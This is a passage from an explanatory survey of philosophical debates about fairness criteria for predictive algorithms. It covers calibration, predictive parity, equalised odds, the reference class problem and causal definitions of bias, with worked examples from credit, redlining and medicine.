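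Stewart and colleagues show that base rate tracking has the same kind of conflict with equalised odds as calibration does. Nielsen and Stewart have since proposed a weaker condition called Spanning in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024). Calibration implies Spanning, and a score can satisfy both Spanning and equalised odds outside the trivial cases.

### Comparing matched people

Beigang (2023) tries to keep both predictive parity and equalised odds by changing who gets compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an auditor would match people from the two groups who are alike in everything except group membership, then check both criteria among the matched pairs.

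In the two-group example, matching people by score leaves the same people as Canetti and colleagues' rule, which made no decision for some people. Every rate is then equal across the two groups at every threshold, so the apparent unfairness in the error rates was due entirely to people who had no match.

The result of the redlining audit depends on which features the auditor uses to match applicants. If the auditor matches them by neighbourhood and credit record, the bank passes, because neighbours get the same score. If the auditor matches them only by credit record, the bank fails, because it approves 700 of 800 reliable white applicants and 175 of 575 reliable Black applicants. Someone has to decide whether living in the South is a legitimate difference between two applicants or part of the disadvantage, because this can't be determined from the data.

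Some philosophers deny that one can hold everything except race constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories partly consist of the features that go with them. If facing segregation and lower pay is part of being Black in the United States, a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same income and address do not differ only in race.

### Whether a calibrated score "means the same thing"

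Hedden and others defend calibration by saying that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hellman, who favours a different measure of fairness, describes calibration in the same way. Hu argues that this description is a mistake, because every person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, eight equally large groups of people all have a score of 8:

| | Male, 35 | Female, 35 | Male, 20 | Female, 20 |
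|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

Among people who score 8, the outcome rate is 80% for Black people, for white people, and at each age, but it is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Suppose Emily, a white woman of 20, scores 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% given only her race or only her age, 67.5% given only her sex, and 70% given all three.

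Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's probability depends on which class we put them in, and there is no agreed way to choose. Calibration by race shows what Emily's score means for her only if race is the right class for her and everyone else with a score. Hu thinks this is very unlikely. Someone who had a method for finding each person's right class could look up the probability directly and wouldn't need calibration to guarantee it.

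A defender of predictive rate parity can claim only that scores mean the same on average for each group. Hu replies that this is a much weaker claim. Courts sentence particular people, who differ from the average member of their group. Adding more groups, as multicalibration does, helps with accuracy but cannot fully solve the problem, since only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

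Hu's argument succeeds against the claim that parity gives each individual the right probability. It is weaker against Kleinberg and colleagues' argument about incentives. A judge who sees only a score and a defendant's race has no reason to consider race if the score has parity between races, whatever the defendant's "real" probability may be. Parity no longer guarantees this when the judge also knows the defendant's sex, as judges always do. Hu leaves open that calibration might be connected to fairness in some other way, such as by helping auditors find problems.

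### Scores that ignore group membership

Another of Hedden's footnotes gives a more troubling counterexample. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. A predictor that ignores the rooms can't tell people apart. If the rooms hold the same number of people, its best option is to give everyone a score of 0.2. Parity then fails, because people with that score get heads 10% of the time in room A and 30% of the time in room B. Random scores would fail too. The only way to achieve calibration is to score people by their room.

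If ignoring group membership is fair, this predictor is fair even though it lacks parity, so fairness doesn't need parity. If fairness does need parity, it sometimes requires scoring people by group. Hedden considers that some unfairness may be unavoidable here, but would rather give up the requirement to ignore groups.

That is easier to accept for rooms than for race. The credit scores that Bakker and colleagues studied leave out race and understate Black borrowers' risk compared with white borrowers', which helps many Black borrowers get credit. If this violation of parity is unfair to anyone, it is unfair to the white borrowers, but presumably few people would call the score unfair for that reason. In medicine, leaving out race can instead put Black patients at a disadvantage. The breast cancer model without race underestimated Black women's risk and would have directed less screening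 to them.

*Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter by Barocas and colleagues, describes views of equality of opportunity that help explain the disagreement. The narrow view is that decision-makers should treat people alike if they are similarly qualified now. The middle view is that they should also discount differences caused by past injustice. Recalibrating the credit score by race fits the narrow view. The middle view would give a lender reason to leave the score unchanged, at least if the difference in repayment stems from injustice. But Barocas and colleagues warn that applying this view fully could mean lending to people who cannot repay.

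The book chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with hiring. It argues that when people hire without algorithms, we do not regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why an algorithm should have to meet a different standard. An employer might respond that we rarely check whether people's hiring judgments are calibrated. If a manager knew that their "strong" rating reliably meant less for one group than another, many people would want the manager to address it.

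### The causal objection

Traag and Waltman reject judging fairness by comparing predictions with outcomes. They define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as a causal effect, direct or indirect, in which at least one step is a bias. They consider a prediction unfair with respect to race if it contains a racial disparity. Whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that cannot be answered from data.

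By Traag and Waltman's definition of fairness, a score with predictive rate parity can be unfair. Suppose that racial bias affects people's incomes, and banks set credit card limits according to income alone. A model that predicts the limits from income will have parity, because people with the same income have the same limit whatever their race. But racial bias still affects the predictions through income, so they are unfair by this definition.

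A score can also be fair without parity. In the second example, people of different religions have different tastes in music, and taste affects whether someone plays the piano. A model predicts taste from piano playing. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B like classical music, and in both groups half of those who like it play the piano, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Then 88% of the pianists in group A like classical music (0.30 of 0.34), and 68% of those in group B do (0.15 of 0.22). Both sets of pianists get the same score, so parity fails even though no one has wronged anyone.

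The objection applies to every criterion that uses only scores, outcomes and groups. A second society could have the same numbers but an innocent cause for its income gap. Its outcome curves, error rates and selection rates would be identical to those of the first, so any such criterion would be met in both societies or in neither. If only one of the societies is fair, the criterion misclassifies one of them.

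The causal definition also has problems. It counts everything that results from even one bias as unfair, so almost any useful prediction about people would be unfair in a society with a long history of discrimination. Several causal models usually fit the same data, and researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a person had been of another race.

Hedden would instead say that the predictor in the credit example is fair and that the injustice lies in how people came by their incomes. Hedden compares this with charging drivers to enter a crowded city, which is harder on the poor. The best response may be to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, instead of using the charge to address both congestion and inequality. Where no such remedy is politically possible, Hedden accepts that there may be good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm.

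The difference matters because a remedy has to address the right cause. In the redlining example, using neighbourhoods to judge applicants may be unjustified, in which case the bank should change its score. Suppose instead that neighbourhood were legitimate to consider, but landlords had kept Black families out of the North. The racial disparity would remain, but the wrong to correct would be in housing. The bank's scores and repayment records would look the same in both cases.
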